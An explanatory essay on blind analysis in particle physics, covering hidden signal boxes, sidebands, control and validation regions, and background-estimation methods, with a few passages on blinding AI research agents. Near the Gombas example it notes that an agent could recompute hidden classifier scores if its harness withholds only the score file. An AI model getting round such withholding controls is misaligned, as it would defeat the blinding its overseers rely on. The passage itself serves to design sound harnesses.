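# Control regions, sidebands and simulation: what may be examined before the result is opened, in physics and in automated research

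## What blinded physicists hide and what they may still examine

In a blind analysis, researchers fix their methods before they see the result. In particle physics, where the practice has spread since about 1990, they usually hide the part of the data that holds the answer, work out every step of the analysis on the rest, and only then look at the hidden part. This is meant to keep them from steering, even unknowingly, toward the answer they expect or want. Frank Dunnington used a similar precaution as early as 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, so he asked his machinist to build it near 340 degrees but not exactly there. Dunnington measured the true angle only when he was ready to publish, as Roodman recounts in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*.

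Most particle physics involves counting events. An event is one recorded particle interaction, a collision or a decay, together with everything the detector measured about it. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, protons collide about a billion times a second, but the detectors can store only up to a thousand events in that time, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). Analysts then keep a small subset of the stored events by applying selection cuts, which are conditions such as containing a muon and an electron of opposite charge, or a particle above some energy. The events that pass are either signal, which comes from the effect the physicists are looking for, or background, which comes from ordinary processes that look the same in the detector. The outcome, meaning the quantity the experiment is meant to determine, is often just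 the number of events that pass minus the number expected from background alone.

### How knowing the answer biases an analysis

Most cuts have no single right value. Any threshold within a fairly wide range may give an equally sensitive measurement, so the analyst picks one more or less arbitrarily. The result still moves a little with each choice, because moving the threshold changes which events are included. If the analyst watches the result while choosing, the choice can drift toward values that give the preferred answer. Physicists call this experimenter's bias. For one cut, the bias is about as large as the statistical uncertainty of the measurement.

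Over many cuts it adds up. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, work through a case with no signal in it at all. Let $N$ background events lie in the region where the signal would appear, and apply $m$ cuts in a row. In the long run cut $i$ passes a fraction $A_i$ of such events. In this particular data set, after some tuning, it passes a slightly larger fraction $A'_i$. The apparent signal is the number of surplus events divided by the ordinary statistical fluctuation, the square root of the expected number:

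$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{A'_i}{A_i} - 1\right)\sqrt{N \prod_{i=1}^{m} A_i}$$

If ten cuts each pass 90 percent of events, about 872 out of 2,500 should survive, since 0.9 to the tenth power is 0.349. If each cut passes 1 percent more events than it should, the number of survivors rises by a factor of 1.01 to the tenth power, or 1.105, to about 963. The expected fluctuation is 29.5, so the surplus of 91 is 3.1 standard deviations. Chance alone produces an upward fluctuation that large about once in a thousand tries, and physicists would normally start to talk about evidence for something new.

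Klein and Roodman admit that it is not very easy to gain 1 percent at every cut. At the first cut, about 2,250 of the 2,500 events pass, with a random scatter of 15 events, or 0.7 percent, so a gain of 1 percent takes some luck or some work. It is easier by the tenth cut, when fewer events remain and the scatter has grown to 1.1 percent. An analyst who introduced half as much bias per cut would end up with only 1.5 standard deviations. The example is best read as a demonstration of how little tuning it takes to bias a result, not as an estimate of what typically happens.

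In 1984 the Crystal Ball collaboration reported a new particle, the zeta, from a peak in a spectrum of photon energies. Harrison's *Blind Analysis* lists the cuts behind the peak, including some arbitrary-looking limits on the number of particles and an extra set of "tuning" cuts. The physicists had chosen the cuts while looking at the data. The peak vanished without one of them, a condition on the angle between the photon and the nearest other particles. The same collaboration later analysed a second batch of data blind and found no zeta.

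In searches for very rare processes, the treatment of a single event can bias the result. Almost any event has something odd about it if one looks long enough, so a physicist who expects nothing can find a reason to discard the one awkward candidate, and the experiment then reports a stricter limit than the data justify. Someone hoping for a discovery can also find a reason to keep it. Whole blocks of data can be selected in the same way. In the mid-1960s a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saw a meson called the A2 apparently split into two peaks, and theorists spent several years trying to explain it. Harrison reports that in 1971 the group's spokesman revealed that they had discarded entire runs in which the split did not appear, citing "running conditions".

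Bias can also enter through the decision to stop, which Klein and Roodman think is probably the most common way. An analysis has no natural end. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the usual routine, in which the analyst compares the result with accepted theory and looks for a bug if the two disagree. There probably is one. The analyst fixes it, compares again, and repeats this until the result agrees, then stops looking, even if bugs remain. This biases results toward the accepted value, whereas tuning cuts more often biases them toward a discovery.

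It is hard to establish how much of this bias there has been. Klein and Roodman took past measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, and asked whether they lie closer to the average that physicists accepted at the time or to the modern value. They used chi-squared, the sum of the squared distances in units of the stated uncertainty, which should be near the number of degrees of freedom (roughly the number of measurements). It was 131 for 83 degrees of freedom around the averages accepted at the time, and 250 for about 82 around the modern values. So the measurements do cluster near what physicists already believed. But this could also happen because experimenters who share a technique share its errors, and Klein and Roodman do not claim to have proved bias. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) goes further and calls blinding overkill for a problem that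 may not exist. It notes that the large jumps in these histories coincide with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that they came from new techniques rather than from changes in what physicists believed.

That objection seems fair when applied to the histories. The zeta and the split A2 are better evidence, because in both cases someone could identify the choice that had produced the signal. Prevention also has a practical advantage, since a physicist who suspects a miscalibrated detector can measure the error or widen the stated uncertainty to cover it, but nobody knows how to do either for an unconscious preference.

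### The hidden box

Experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory searched for a long-lived neutral kaon, an unstable particle, decaying into only a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, forbids this decay, so a single event could have mattered a great deal. The experiment could have detected the decay even if it occurred in only about one in a hundred billion kaon decays. If the physicists had been free to adjust the final cuts, they could have thrown away a discovery because it was suspiciously close to the edge of the expected region.

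They used two variables. The first was the mass of the parent particle, calculated from the energies and directions of the muon and the electron. For a true signal, this is the kaon's mass. The second was the square of the pair's transverse momentum, the part of its momentum at right angles to the kaon's path. The square is close to zero if the muon and the electron are the only products, because their sideways momenta cancel. The main background was a common decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino, in which the pion turned into a muon in flight. The neutrino carries off energy and momentum undetected, so the calculated mass is mostly lower for these events.

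*Improved upper limit on the branching ratio B(K0L→μ±e∓)* (1993) describes a search for kaons that decay into a muon and an electron. The physicists hid the events in a box around the values that a true signal would have in the two variables they used. They tuned their many cuts on events outside the box, with a squared transverse momentum above 144 (MeV/c)², and opened it once the cuts were final. The box was empty, so the paper reports an upper limit. At 90 percent confidence, fewer than 3.9 in every hundred billion of these kaons decay this way, or 3.3 with earlier data included. The empty box is more convincing than it would be in an open analysis, because nobody could have emptied it by moving a cut.

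Roodman knew of no earlier hidden box, but blinding itself is older, even leaving Dunnington aside. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces it in particle physics to Luis Alvarez, who noticed that a group claiming to have found free quarks made several corrections to its data and chose which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks.

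### The regions and their names

E871, the successor to E791 at Brookhaven, looked for the same decay in data from 1995 and 1996. *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation*, by Ambrose, Arroyo and colleagues, describes the search in enough detail to illustrate the field's vocabulary.

The **signal region** is the part of the data where the effect would appear. In E871 it was a small area around the kaon's mass, about 498 MeV/c², at nearly zero transverse momentum. The **closed region** is everything the physicists hide. In E871 it was larger than the signal region, covering masses from 490 to 505 MeV/c² with a squared transverse momentum below 100 (MeV/c)². The margin let the physicists settle the exact signal region later.

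A **sideband** is data next to the signal region in the same variable. Here, events with the right mass but a squared transverse momentum between 100 and 900 (MeV/c)² are a sideband. Their momentum does not balance, so they cannot be well-measured signal. They passed through the same detector and the same cuts as any background inside the box, so the physicists can use them to estimate that background.

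A **control region** is a sample rich in one particular background and nearly free of signal. E871's most troublesome background was again the pion decay. When the detector measures such an event correctly, the calculated mass cannot exceed 489.3 MeV/c², which is safely outside the box. Occasionally the electron bounced off the thin material at the front of the detector, and the change of angle raised the calculated mass. In these events, momentum was split unevenly between the two particles, and the transverse momentum in the plane of the decay was large. Ambrose and colleagues used these events as a control region, though they do not call them that. They studied them among the high-mass events outside the closed region and so learned which cuts would remove them.

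A **validation region** lies between the control region and the signal region, and physicists use it to check the background prediction but not to make it. In the kaon search it could be a strip of the sideband just outside the box. The analysts would leave that strip out of their background estimate, predict how many events it should contain, and then count them. Baak, Besjes and colleagues (2014), in *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis*, describe this as the normal order of work in searches at ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. The physicists compare prediction and data in the signal region, a step known as unblinding or opening the box, only when the two agree in the validation regions. A validation region closer to the signal region provides a more relevant test, but more true signal may spill into it, which physicists call signal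 contamination.

**Simulation**, which physicists also call Monte Carlo, means events that a computer generates from a model of the physics and the detector. Nobody had ever seen a kaon decay into a muon and an electron, so only simulation could show how the decay would look in the apparatus. E871's physicists also used simulation to identify the bouncing electrons, and they could check that explanation against real events outside the closed region. Their final cuts reduced the expected background in the signal region from about one event to 0.1. They then opened the closed region, found the signal region empty, and set an upper limit of 4.7 such decays per million million kaon decays.

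All of this depended on two conditions, which Klein and Roodman state for hidden boxes generally. The physicists must know where the signal would appear and what it would look like, and they must be able to estimate the background inside the box without using any event in it. A search for a new particle of unknown mass fails the first condition, because the physicists don't know where to put the box. Guessing the wrong place can also make them miss a signal. The physicist Burt Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare pion decay in which everyone concentrated on suppressing backgrounds, because an earlier experiment had put the rate below one in a million. They then heard that CERN had seen the decay at a rate of about one in ten thousand. Richter changed one setting and saw the decay, which they could have seen from the first day.

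When hiding a box of events will not work, physicists can sometimes hide the numerical result instead and leave all the events open. In KTeV, an experiment that measured a small asymmetry in kaon decays, the fitting program added a secret constant to the result. The physicists could then examine almost everything except the one ratio that would have revealed the true result. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes the general aim as keeping open whatever real data the analysts can study without learning how those data affect the result.

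### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding protects only against the analyst's bias. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy found that neutrinos sent from CERN seemed to arrive sooner than light would have. One cause, according to *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012), was a faulty connection in the optical fibre that carried the satellite time signal to the experiment's master clock. The physicists had measured the delay along that fibre as 40,996 nanoseconds in 2006, but *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) puts the effective delay during data-taking at 41,069 nanoseconds. Hiding the arrival times from the analysts would not have changed that 73-nanosecond difference. Blinding also cannot correct a wrong model. If a simulation leaves out a background, even a perfectly blind analysis will count that background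 as signal.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* makes the stronger complaint that blinding gets in the way of finding such faults, because a strange result is often the first sign of a broken instrument. This drawback is the main reason to hide as little as possible, which Klein and Roodman recommend. They also see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong merely because the analysis was blind. The authors can correct it after opening the box, as long as they say what they changed.

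The same problem arises when the analyst is a research agent, an AI system that designs, runs and writes up experiments largely by itself. The false signal in the ten-cut calculation does not depend on the analyst's hopes or reputation, because any procedure that picks cuts by their effect on the result will produce it. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carried out whole analyses of archived collider data, under a standing instruction to stay out of the signal region until a human approved. Among physicists the closed box relies largely on good faith, but an agent runs inside a harness, software that holds the data and controls what the agent can read, so the harness can withhold a file. It has to keep the result hidden until commitment, when the agent's analysis is frozen and can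 no longer change in the light of the outcome. If the harness withholds everything, the agent cannot estimate a background or notice a broken measurement, but the agent may be able to work out the result if it is given the wrong table or plot. Whoever designs the harness therefore has to establish what it can release before commitment.

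## Deciding what must stay closed

Deciding what to hide comes before deciding what to release. The first step is to write the outcome down as a specific calculation. The second is to list every variable and data set from which somebody could calculate it, including those that nobody plans to use that way. The last is to close the smallest part of that list that makes the calculation impossible and leave everything else open.

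Withholding a single number can be enough to keep a result hidden. In 1985 a group at the University of California at Irvine tested Newton's inverse-square law of gravity by measuring how strongly nearby masses twisted a suspended balance. They hoped to detect deviations as small as one part in ten thousand. According to Klein and Roodman, the group chose to know the mass of one 43-gram weight only to 1 percent, while someone outside the collaboration kept the exact value. That uncertainty kept them from working out the result, but they could still study everything else about the apparatus.

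A list of what must stay closed can easily miss something. BaBar, a California experiment on particles called B mesons, hid the fitted value of an asymmetry, but a plot of the decay times would still have shown the asymmetry, so the physicists had to alter the plot too. But much of the data that may look sensitive is harmless. Pictures of single events and readings from single electronic channels usually contain no information about the result, and MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, left such things open for its whole data set. Klein and Roodman make an exception for open-ended searches for rare events, because a physicist who has noticed a few strange events by eye will probably design a search that keeps them.

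### How large to make the box

If the closed set is a region of the data, it should be somewhat larger than the expected signal region. The physicists can then shrink the final signal region as they learn more about the background, but they cannot extend it beyond the closed region. They have already examined the events just outside and tuned their cuts on them, so they would know which events an extension would add.

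How much larger the box should be than the expected signal region is a matter of judgement. *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches* (Loer, 2019) describes the trade-off. A tight box leaves more of the neighbouring data open, and those data are usually the best guide to the background inside. But if the physicists are wrong about where the signal lies, perhaps because the energy calibration is off, part of the signal can fall outside a tight box, and they may mistake it for background and remove it. A loose box protects against this, but the physicists then have to estimate the background from data further from the signal, and a fault that affects only the hidden data goes unnoticed until the end. At the extreme, they close all the real data and develop the whole analysis on calibration and simulation.

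When a signal is large, physicists may need to study the signal events to find out how many their cuts remove. In that case, Klein and Roodman advise against hiding those events in a box. If the result depends on a count of events, they suggest instead adding an unknown number of false signal events to the data, removing an unknown number of real ones, or both.

### What four experiments closed

The Higgs boson, the last particle of the Standard Model to be detected, can decay into two photons. The mass calculated from the photons equals the Higgs mass, so the signal is a narrow peak on a smooth background. In 2012 the physicists of CMS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, kept the data between 110 and 140 GeV closed, according to *Higgs Turns 10* by Landsberg (2022), who coordinated the experiment's physics analyses at the time. The window was wider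 for the two-photon decay. *Observation and Measurement of a Standard Model Higgs Boson-like Diphoton Resonance* (Yang, 2015) gives it as 110 to 150 GeV, the whole mass range of that search.

These windows were much wider than the peak. *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) gives a mass resolution of 1.1 GeV for the best-measured photon pairs. If the physicists had known the mass, a box about 7 GeV wide would have covered three times the resolution on either side, but they closed four to six times as much. Earlier searches had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV and from 127 to 600 GeV, and the 2011 data had shown an excess at 124 to 126 GeV. The box covered that excess and the rest of the range still allowed, with a margin at both ends, although Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* describes it as a quarantine around the excess.

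*Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) describes two different closures in the same search. When a Higgs decays into two W bosons, neutrinos escape, so there is no sharp peak. For this decay, the physicists did not open the region where a Higgs of 110 to 140 GeV would appear until the control samples agreed with prediction. For decays into two photons or four leptons (electrons or muons), they settled the analysis using simulation and froze it before looking at any of the 2012 data.

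CMS also reanalysed its 2011 data blind, with changed cuts, although its physicists had already seen the excess there. BaBar's convention was stricter. According to Porter, in *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, when BaBar physicists added new data and re-optimised an analysis they had already opened, they hid the region again but no longer called the result blind. That seems the better rule, since physicists still remember what they saw after the region is hidden again. By that standard, only the 2012 part of the CMS result was blind.

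The calibration also has to be final before the box is opened. After the discovery, CMS more than doubled its data and improved the calibration of its photon energies, and the two-photon signal fell from 4.1 to 3.2 standard deviations. Landsberg explains that small shifts in energy had moved many events across the cuts, so the old and new analyses selected largely different candidates. The physicists spent several months showing that the drop was a statistical fluctuation. Because the result could change that much, an analyst who could see the peak while choosing a calibration could easily have biased the result.

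The BaBar experiment searched for a rare decay of a charged B meson into a kaon, an electron and a positron. The physicists used two variables. One was a comparison of the three particles' energy with the energy a B meson should have, and the other was the meson's mass, calculated using the known beam energy. The signal concentrates in a small rectangle when these variables are plotted against each other. Porter explains that the physicists closed a larger rectangle around it, called the fit region, and tuned their cuts using the data outside it, simulation and control samples, one of which resembled the signal.

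BaBar needed to close the larger rectangle because it fitted signal and background together across the whole fit region, rather than counting events in the small rectangle. Every event in the fit region affected the result, so closing only the small rectangle would have left some of those events visible.

Many recent searches combine dozens of variables in a neural network that scores how much each event resembles signal rather than background. Gombas (2025), in *Search for a Heavy-philic W' Boson Using Proton-Proton Collisions*, looked in ATLAS data for a hypothetical heavy particle that interacts only with top and bottom quarks. The result came from a fit to the network's scores, so Gombas kept the scores of real events in the two signal regions closed. Gombas left open a control region dominated by ordinary top-quark pairs, which was safe because hardly any signal could reach it and useful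 because it showed whether the simulation described the main background. Gombas chose the cuts and the network's design using simulation and an artificial data set built to match the prediction exactly. The search found no significant excess.

This closure works for every mass that Gombas tested, since all the tests used the same hidden scores. Its weakness is that anyone with the trained network and the input variables of the hidden events can recalculate the scores. Physicists can agree not to do that, but a research agent could still do it if its harness withheld only the file of scores.

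**Labels**

Physicists used the STAR detector at Brookhaven to compare collisions of ruthenium nuclei with collisions of zirconium nuclei, looking for an electric current driven by the magnetic field the collisions produce. Both nuclei have 96 protons and neutrons in total, but ruthenium has 44 protons and zirconium has 40, so ruthenium collisions produce a stronger field while most other conditions stay the same. The physicists expected the quantity they measured to differ by only about 3 percent between the two samples.

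Since the outcome was a difference between two samples, the physicists could hide it by hiding which sample was which. *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) lists what else they had to hide. Each half-hour run contained only one kind of nucleus, so they disguised the run numbers, event numbers, timestamps and accelerator fill numbers. They also hid the counting rates of detectors near the beam, and discarded about 10 percent of events at random so that nobody could identify the nucleus from a running counter.

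The experimenters considered scrambling the events, for example by randomising the sign of each particle's charge, but rejected the idea because analysts could not then correct for the detector's different efficiency for positive and negative particles. Instead, they released the data in stages. Analysts first received files that mixed the two kinds of nucleus, which they used to develop their code before freezing it. They then received separate runs under false run numbers, each with too few events to reveal the nucleus, and could make only the corrections that vary from run to run. Finally, they received the true labels. Calibration experts needed the labels earlier, so they saw them and took no part in the blind analyses.

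In an AI experiment that compares two training methods, file names, timestamps and run lengths may reveal which method was used as clearly as a label would.

### When nobody knows where the signal is

A search for a new particle usually looks for a bump that could be anywhere in a mass spectrum. To be sure of covering it, physicists would have to close the whole spectrum, which would leave no sidebands. Dark-matter searches have a similar problem, because the relevant range of energies depends heavily on the particle's unknown mass. Loer adds that most searches for very light dark matter also lack a good variable for separating signal from background, so there is little useful data outside any closed region.

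These searches need protection at least as much as the others. Some reported bumps turned out to be artifacts, and the more places a bump could appear, the more likely chance is to produce one somewhere. Klein and Roodman conclude that only one of their methods is readily usable here. In that method, analysts divide the data, develop the analysis on one part and apply it unchanged to the rest. The first part shows where to look for a bump, and a bump created by tuning the cuts should not reappear at the same mass in the second. The Higgs search worked partly in this way, using the 2012 data to test a signal that the 2011 data had suggested at 125 GeV.

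Dividing the data still leaves the analyst with some choices. As Loer points out, two background curves may fit the open part equally well, and the analyst can still pick the one that gives the expected signal.

Many physicists do such searches open. BaBar generally did not blind its exploratory analyses, and one of them discovered a new meson, the DsJ(2317), although Porter warns that open searches have often misled people. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, defends open searches for spectra such as the combined mass of two jets (sprays of particles). Theory predicts the background in these spectra to a few percent, but the data are precise to a few parts in a thousand, so any prediction made before opening would be too imprecise to test the data against. Chekanov prefers that analysts use standard selections from groups not directly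 involved in the search, look at the spectrum directly, and then check any bump thoroughly.

This argument is partly convincing. If someone else has fixed the selection, the analyst has no cuts to tune, and tuning cuts is the main thing blinding would have prevented. But the analyst still chooses a smooth curve for the background. Chekanov also observes that no unexpected discovery beyond the Standard Model has come from a traditional blind analysis in recent decades. This is weak evidence because, as Gombas notes, nobody has discovered a particle beyond the Standard Model by any method.

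### The cost of closing too much

The most common complaint about blind analysis is the time it takes. According to Symmetry, blind analyses are harder to design and take longer than open ones, and some scientists end up spending time on fake data.

Some cross-checks also have to wait until the box is open. Klein and Roodman reply that in the experiments they reviewed, blinding slowed the work only to the extent that analysts checked it more carefully before opening the box. The stage after opening can be quick. CMS announced the Higgs 19 days after opening its data, and KTeV, the kaon experiment that hid its result behind a secret constant, published its first result one week after removing the constant. But these are successful examples, and they do not show how much time blinding adds for a typical group.

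A more serious worry is that a blind analysis will miss something obvious. The standard example is Burton Richter's story of a pion decay that his group could have seen on the first day. Robert Golub, in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, presents it as a case where blinding obstructed an experiment, but nothing in Richter's account suggests that data were hidden. The group looked in the wrong place because they trusted an earlier limit. The story is still a fair warning, because a large closed box could force the same mistake on people who would otherwise have looked around. Klein and Roodman answer that full access to a small part of the data would have revealed so large a signal.

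Golub gives two more examples. KTeV hid the sign of its result as well as adding the constant, so that the physicists could not tell which way a correction had moved the answer. They had to reveal the sign early because they could not fully evaluate their systematic errors without it. Golub concludes that the blinding was overzealous. That seems right, but KTeV only needed to hide less, since the constant stayed in place and still hid the result. In the second example, the physicists on the Irvine gravity experiment published their blind result even though they later improved the analysis. Golub calls this publishing a result known to be wrong. That seems too harsh, since a later improvement does not show that the first result was wrong, and the group published the improved analysis too.

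Most of these problems come from closing too much data, so closing less avoids them. That does not help when the problem is inside the signal region, which even the tightest box has to cover. In the second run of CDMSlite, a dark-matter search, a source of clustered background events suddenly appeared in that region, and Loer notes that a blind box would have hidden them. Physicists on LUX, another dark-matter experiment, also needed to see rare background events wherever they occurred. They left all their data open and had colleagues outside the analysis mix in fake signals, so that nobody analysing the data knew which events were real.

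## Predicting the background from sidebands and control regions

An error in the predicted background can look like a signal in the closed region or hide a real one. The usual prediction methods are short calculations, but each depends on an assumption about the background that nobody can check directly while the region is closed.

### Scaling the sidebands

Suppose a signal would appear in a 10 GeV window of a mass spectrum, with an open 20 GeV sideband on either side. The sidebands contain 800 events over 40 GeV, or 20 events per GeV, so the analyst expects 200 background events in the window. The statistical fluctuation on 800 events is 28, which the analyst also divides by four, giving a prediction of 200 ± 7.

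This works if the background is linear across the whole 50 GeV. The background may slope, because the sidebands are symmetric and the extra events on one side make up for the missing events on the other. Curvature does not cancel this way. If the background falls exponentially by a factor of 2.7 across that range, 800 sideband events correspond to only 190 in the window, so the prediction is 10 events too high. That error is larger than the prediction's stated uncertainty, and it would make a real signal look 10 events smaller than it is.

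Sidebands only 5 GeV wide would reduce that error to about 2 events but double the statistical uncertainty to 14. Collecting more data reduces only the statistical uncertainty. With a hundred times as many events, it would fall from 3.5 percent to 0.35 percent, but the wide sidebands would still overestimate the background by 5 percent. The analyst can replace the straight line with a fitted curve, but two curves may fit the open part equally well, as Loer pointed out for divided data.

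### Transfer factors

Some backgrounds have no useful sideband, for example because the signal is too broad. The analyst can then count events in a control region and use simulation to work out how many to expect in the signal region:

$$N_{\text{signal region}}^{\text{predicted}} = N_{\text{control region}}^{\text{data}} \times \frac{N_{\text{signal region}}^{\text{simulated}}}{N_{\text{control region}}^{\text{simulated}}}$$

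If the simulation puts 1,200 background events in the control region and 60 in the signal region, the transfer factor is 60 divided by 1,200, or 0.05. If the real control region contains 1,000 events, the predicted background in the signal region is 50 events.

The simulation in this example produced 20 percent too many events, but this does not affect the prediction if the excess is 20 percent in both regions. Mistakes about how often the background process occurs, or how many collisions the detector recorded, cancel in the ratio. A mistake about how the background divides between the two regions does not cancel, and the analyst cannot detect it from the control-region count. Control regions also always contain some events from other processes. If 100 of the 1,000 events are of this kind, the analyst has to subtract them first, and the prediction falls to 45.

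A search often has several backgrounds, each with its own control region, and each region also contains a little of the other backgrounds. Baak and colleagues describe software that fits all the regions together. The fit finds one scaling factor for each main background and treats a shared uncertainty consistently everywhere it has an effect.

### Four regions from two cuts

The ABCD method can work without simulation. It needs two cuts that are independent for background events, meaning that passing one doesn't change an event's chance of passing the other. Region A, the closed signal region, contains the events that pass both cuts. Region B contains those that pass only the first, C those that pass only the second, and D those that fail both.

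If there are $N$ background events, and fractions $p$ and $q$ of them pass the two cuts, then independence gives

$$A = Npq,\quad B = Np(1-q),\quad C = N(1-p)q,\quad D = N(1-p)(1-q)$$

Multiplying B by C and dividing by D leaves $Npq$, so

$$A = \frac{B \times C}{D}$$

With 200 events in B, 150 in C and 600 in D, the prediction for A is 50. Its relative uncertainty is the square root of 1/200 + 1/150 + 1/600, or 11.5 percent, so the prediction is 50 ± 6. The region labels vary between papers. *Dark sector searches with the CMS experiment* (2024), which counts this method among the most widely used of its kind, labels the signal region D.

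*Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025) gives two conditions for the method, that the variables are independent and that the three open regions contain little signal. Independence can fail for a mixture of backgrounds even if it holds for each one. For example, if 500 events come from a process whose events pass each cut 10 percent of the time, and 500 come from another whose events pass the cuts 40 and 30 percent of the time, region A contains 65 background events but the formula predicts 41. An analyst who trusted the formula would see an excess of 24 events with no signal present. This is a good reason to remove or separately estimate all but one of the main backgrounds before using the method.

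### When there is signal in the open regions

If a real signal adds 30 events to A and 20 to B in the ABCD example, B contains 220 events and the background prediction for A rises from 50 to 55. When the analysts open A, they find 80 events and report an excess of 25, which is 5 fewer than the 30 signal events in A.

*ABCDisCo* (2020) shows that the signal fraction in the control regions must be small compared with the signal fraction in the signal region, not just small in itself. In the example, 20 of the 220 events in B are signal, which adds 10 percent to the background there. Signal adds 60 percent in A, so subtracting the predicted background removes one sixth of the signal. If A had contained only 5 signal events, the analysts would have predicted 55 events, found 55, and reported no signal. Weak signals on large backgrounds are therefore the most vulnerable to this error.

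Analysts can correct for this if simulation shows how the signal divides among the regions. *Search for light long-lived neutral particles produced in $pp$ collisions* (2019), an ATLAS search, fits the signal and background in all four regions at once. In the example, the simulation would show two signal events in B for every three in A, and the fit would recover the full 30. The fit has four unknowns (the signal, the background, and the two ratios between background regions), so it needs all four counts. Analysts can write and test the fit in advance, but they cannot run it on the real data until they open A. The fit also works only for the kind of signal they simulated.

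Another ATLAS paper, *Search for pairs of muons with small displacements in $pp$ collisions* (2023), leaves gaps between the control regions and the signal region. It uses different sets of regions for lighter particles, which would have contaminated the original control regions.

Transfer factors have the same weakness, and it can be harder to notice. In the earlier example, the simulation predicted 1,200 events in the control region and the data contained 1,000. Suppose a new particle adds 200 events to the control region and 10 to the signal region. The control region now contains 1,200 events, as simulated, so the analyst makes no correction and predicts 60 background events in the signal region. The signal region contains 50 background events and 10 from the new particle, so the total matches the prediction and the analyst misses the particle. This happens whenever the signal divides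 between the two regions in the same proportion as the background.

*A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) describes a search that covered more than 700 classes of events without assuming any particular new particle. With no specific signal in mind, the physicists could hardly say which regions would be free of one. They took the background directly from simulation, because rescaling it to control data could have absorbed a signal present in both the control data and the data being searched. They planned to use control regions only in a follow-up analysis of any large deviation, where these would give a more reliable background prediction. They found no significant deviation.

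That choice makes sense for a broad first look, but most searches need the precision that control regions provide. To guard against signal contamination, analysts can calculate in advance how much of each plausible signal would fall in each open region. Contamination can also leak information about the result, since an analyst who sees a surplus in B may be able to infer what to expect in A.

### Validation regions and what may be tuned

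A validation region tests the extrapolation from the control regions to the signal region. Analysts apply their method where they can check the answer, which they call a closure test. For the ABCD method, they can divide the open data into four smaller regions, predict the number of events in one from the other three, and compare the prediction with the actual count.

*Search for neutral long-lived particles in $pp$ collisions* (2022) describes an ATLAS search in which one of the two variables was a classifier score. The physicists made a validation region from events with intermediate scores, where they expected little signal, and tested the background prediction there with the boundaries in several places. The predictions agreed with the counts within one standard deviation. The test was also more precise than the final count in the signal region would be. This matters because a prediction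 can match the count in a small validation region by luck. If 25 events are expected, the count will often be off by 5, so a 20 percent error in the method could go unnoticed.

In the ATLAS muon search, the physicists assigned an uncertainty of 40 percent to the background prediction because the closure tests showed imperfect agreement. This made the search less sensitive, but if they had instead kept changing the method until the validation regions agreed, those regions would no longer have tested the method.

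The kind of region determines what an analyst may reasonably tune on it. In sidebands and control regions, the analyst can rescale the simulation, correct its shapes, choose the curve for a fit and adjust cuts to remove background, although any signal in those regions may influence these adjustments. A validation region should not be used for them. If its data disagree with the prediction, the analyst can look for a cause, and fix the method if there is evidence for that cause beyond the disagreement itself. Otherwise it is better to increase the uncertainty. Once someone has used a validation region to choose a correction, it has become a control region, and testing the corrected method requires fresh data. A research agent's harness can record when the agent first read the validation counts and what it changed afterwards.

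The ATLAS physicists kept signal out of the validation data for their general search by choosing broad selections where earlier results had already ruled out any observable signal. This is safe, but it helps little if the background behaves differently in the rare events that the search is about.

### NA62's prediction and its result

NA62, an experiment at CERN, measures how often a positively charged kaon decays into a pion, a neutrino and an antineutrino. The Standard Model predicts about 8 such decays in every hundred billion. The neutrinos escape, so the detector records one kaon going in, one pion coming out and nothing else. The physicists calculate the squared missing mass, which is the squared mass of everything the detector did not see:

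$$m_{\text{miss}}^2 = (P_K - P_\pi)^2$$

Here $P_K$ and $P_\pi$ are the four-momenta (energy and momentum combined) of the kaon and the pion. About one kaon in five decays into a charged and a neutral pion, and these events form a peak at the squared mass of the neutral pion. The neutrino pair has no fixed mass, so the signal spreads to both sides of the peak. The physicists look for it in two regions, R1 below the peak and R2 above it.

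The latest result, *Measurement of the branching ratio of the $K^+\to\pi^+\nu\bar\nu$ decay* (NA62 Collaboration, 2026), uses data from 2023 and 2024 and reports that the events in R1 and R2 stayed masked until the analysis was complete. Its "background regions", where ordinary decays accumulate, serve as control regions. Its "control regions" lie between those and the signal regions, and the physicists used them only to check the prediction, so they are validation regions in the sense used above.

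A decay into two pions becomes background if the detector misses both photons from the neutral pion and also measures the missing mass badly enough to move the event into R1 or R2. To estimate how often the mass is that wrong, the physicists used events in which the detector saw the photons. Those events could not be signal, so it was safe to look at them even at signal-like masses. The signal regions contained 0.00094 times as many of these events as the peak. The physicists multiplied this ratio by the number of events in the peak that passed the full signal selection. The published figures imply about 1,100 such events, which gives a background of about one.

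This is the ABCD method, with missing mass and undetected photons as the two cuts. It assumes that missing the photons is independent of measuring the mass badly. The two are not quite independent when the decay produces an extra photon, so the physicists added 0.13 events for those decays. They treated decays into a muon and a neutrino similarly, using a sample of identified muons. For decays into three charged pions, they took the fraction from simulation, as in an ordinary transfer factor.

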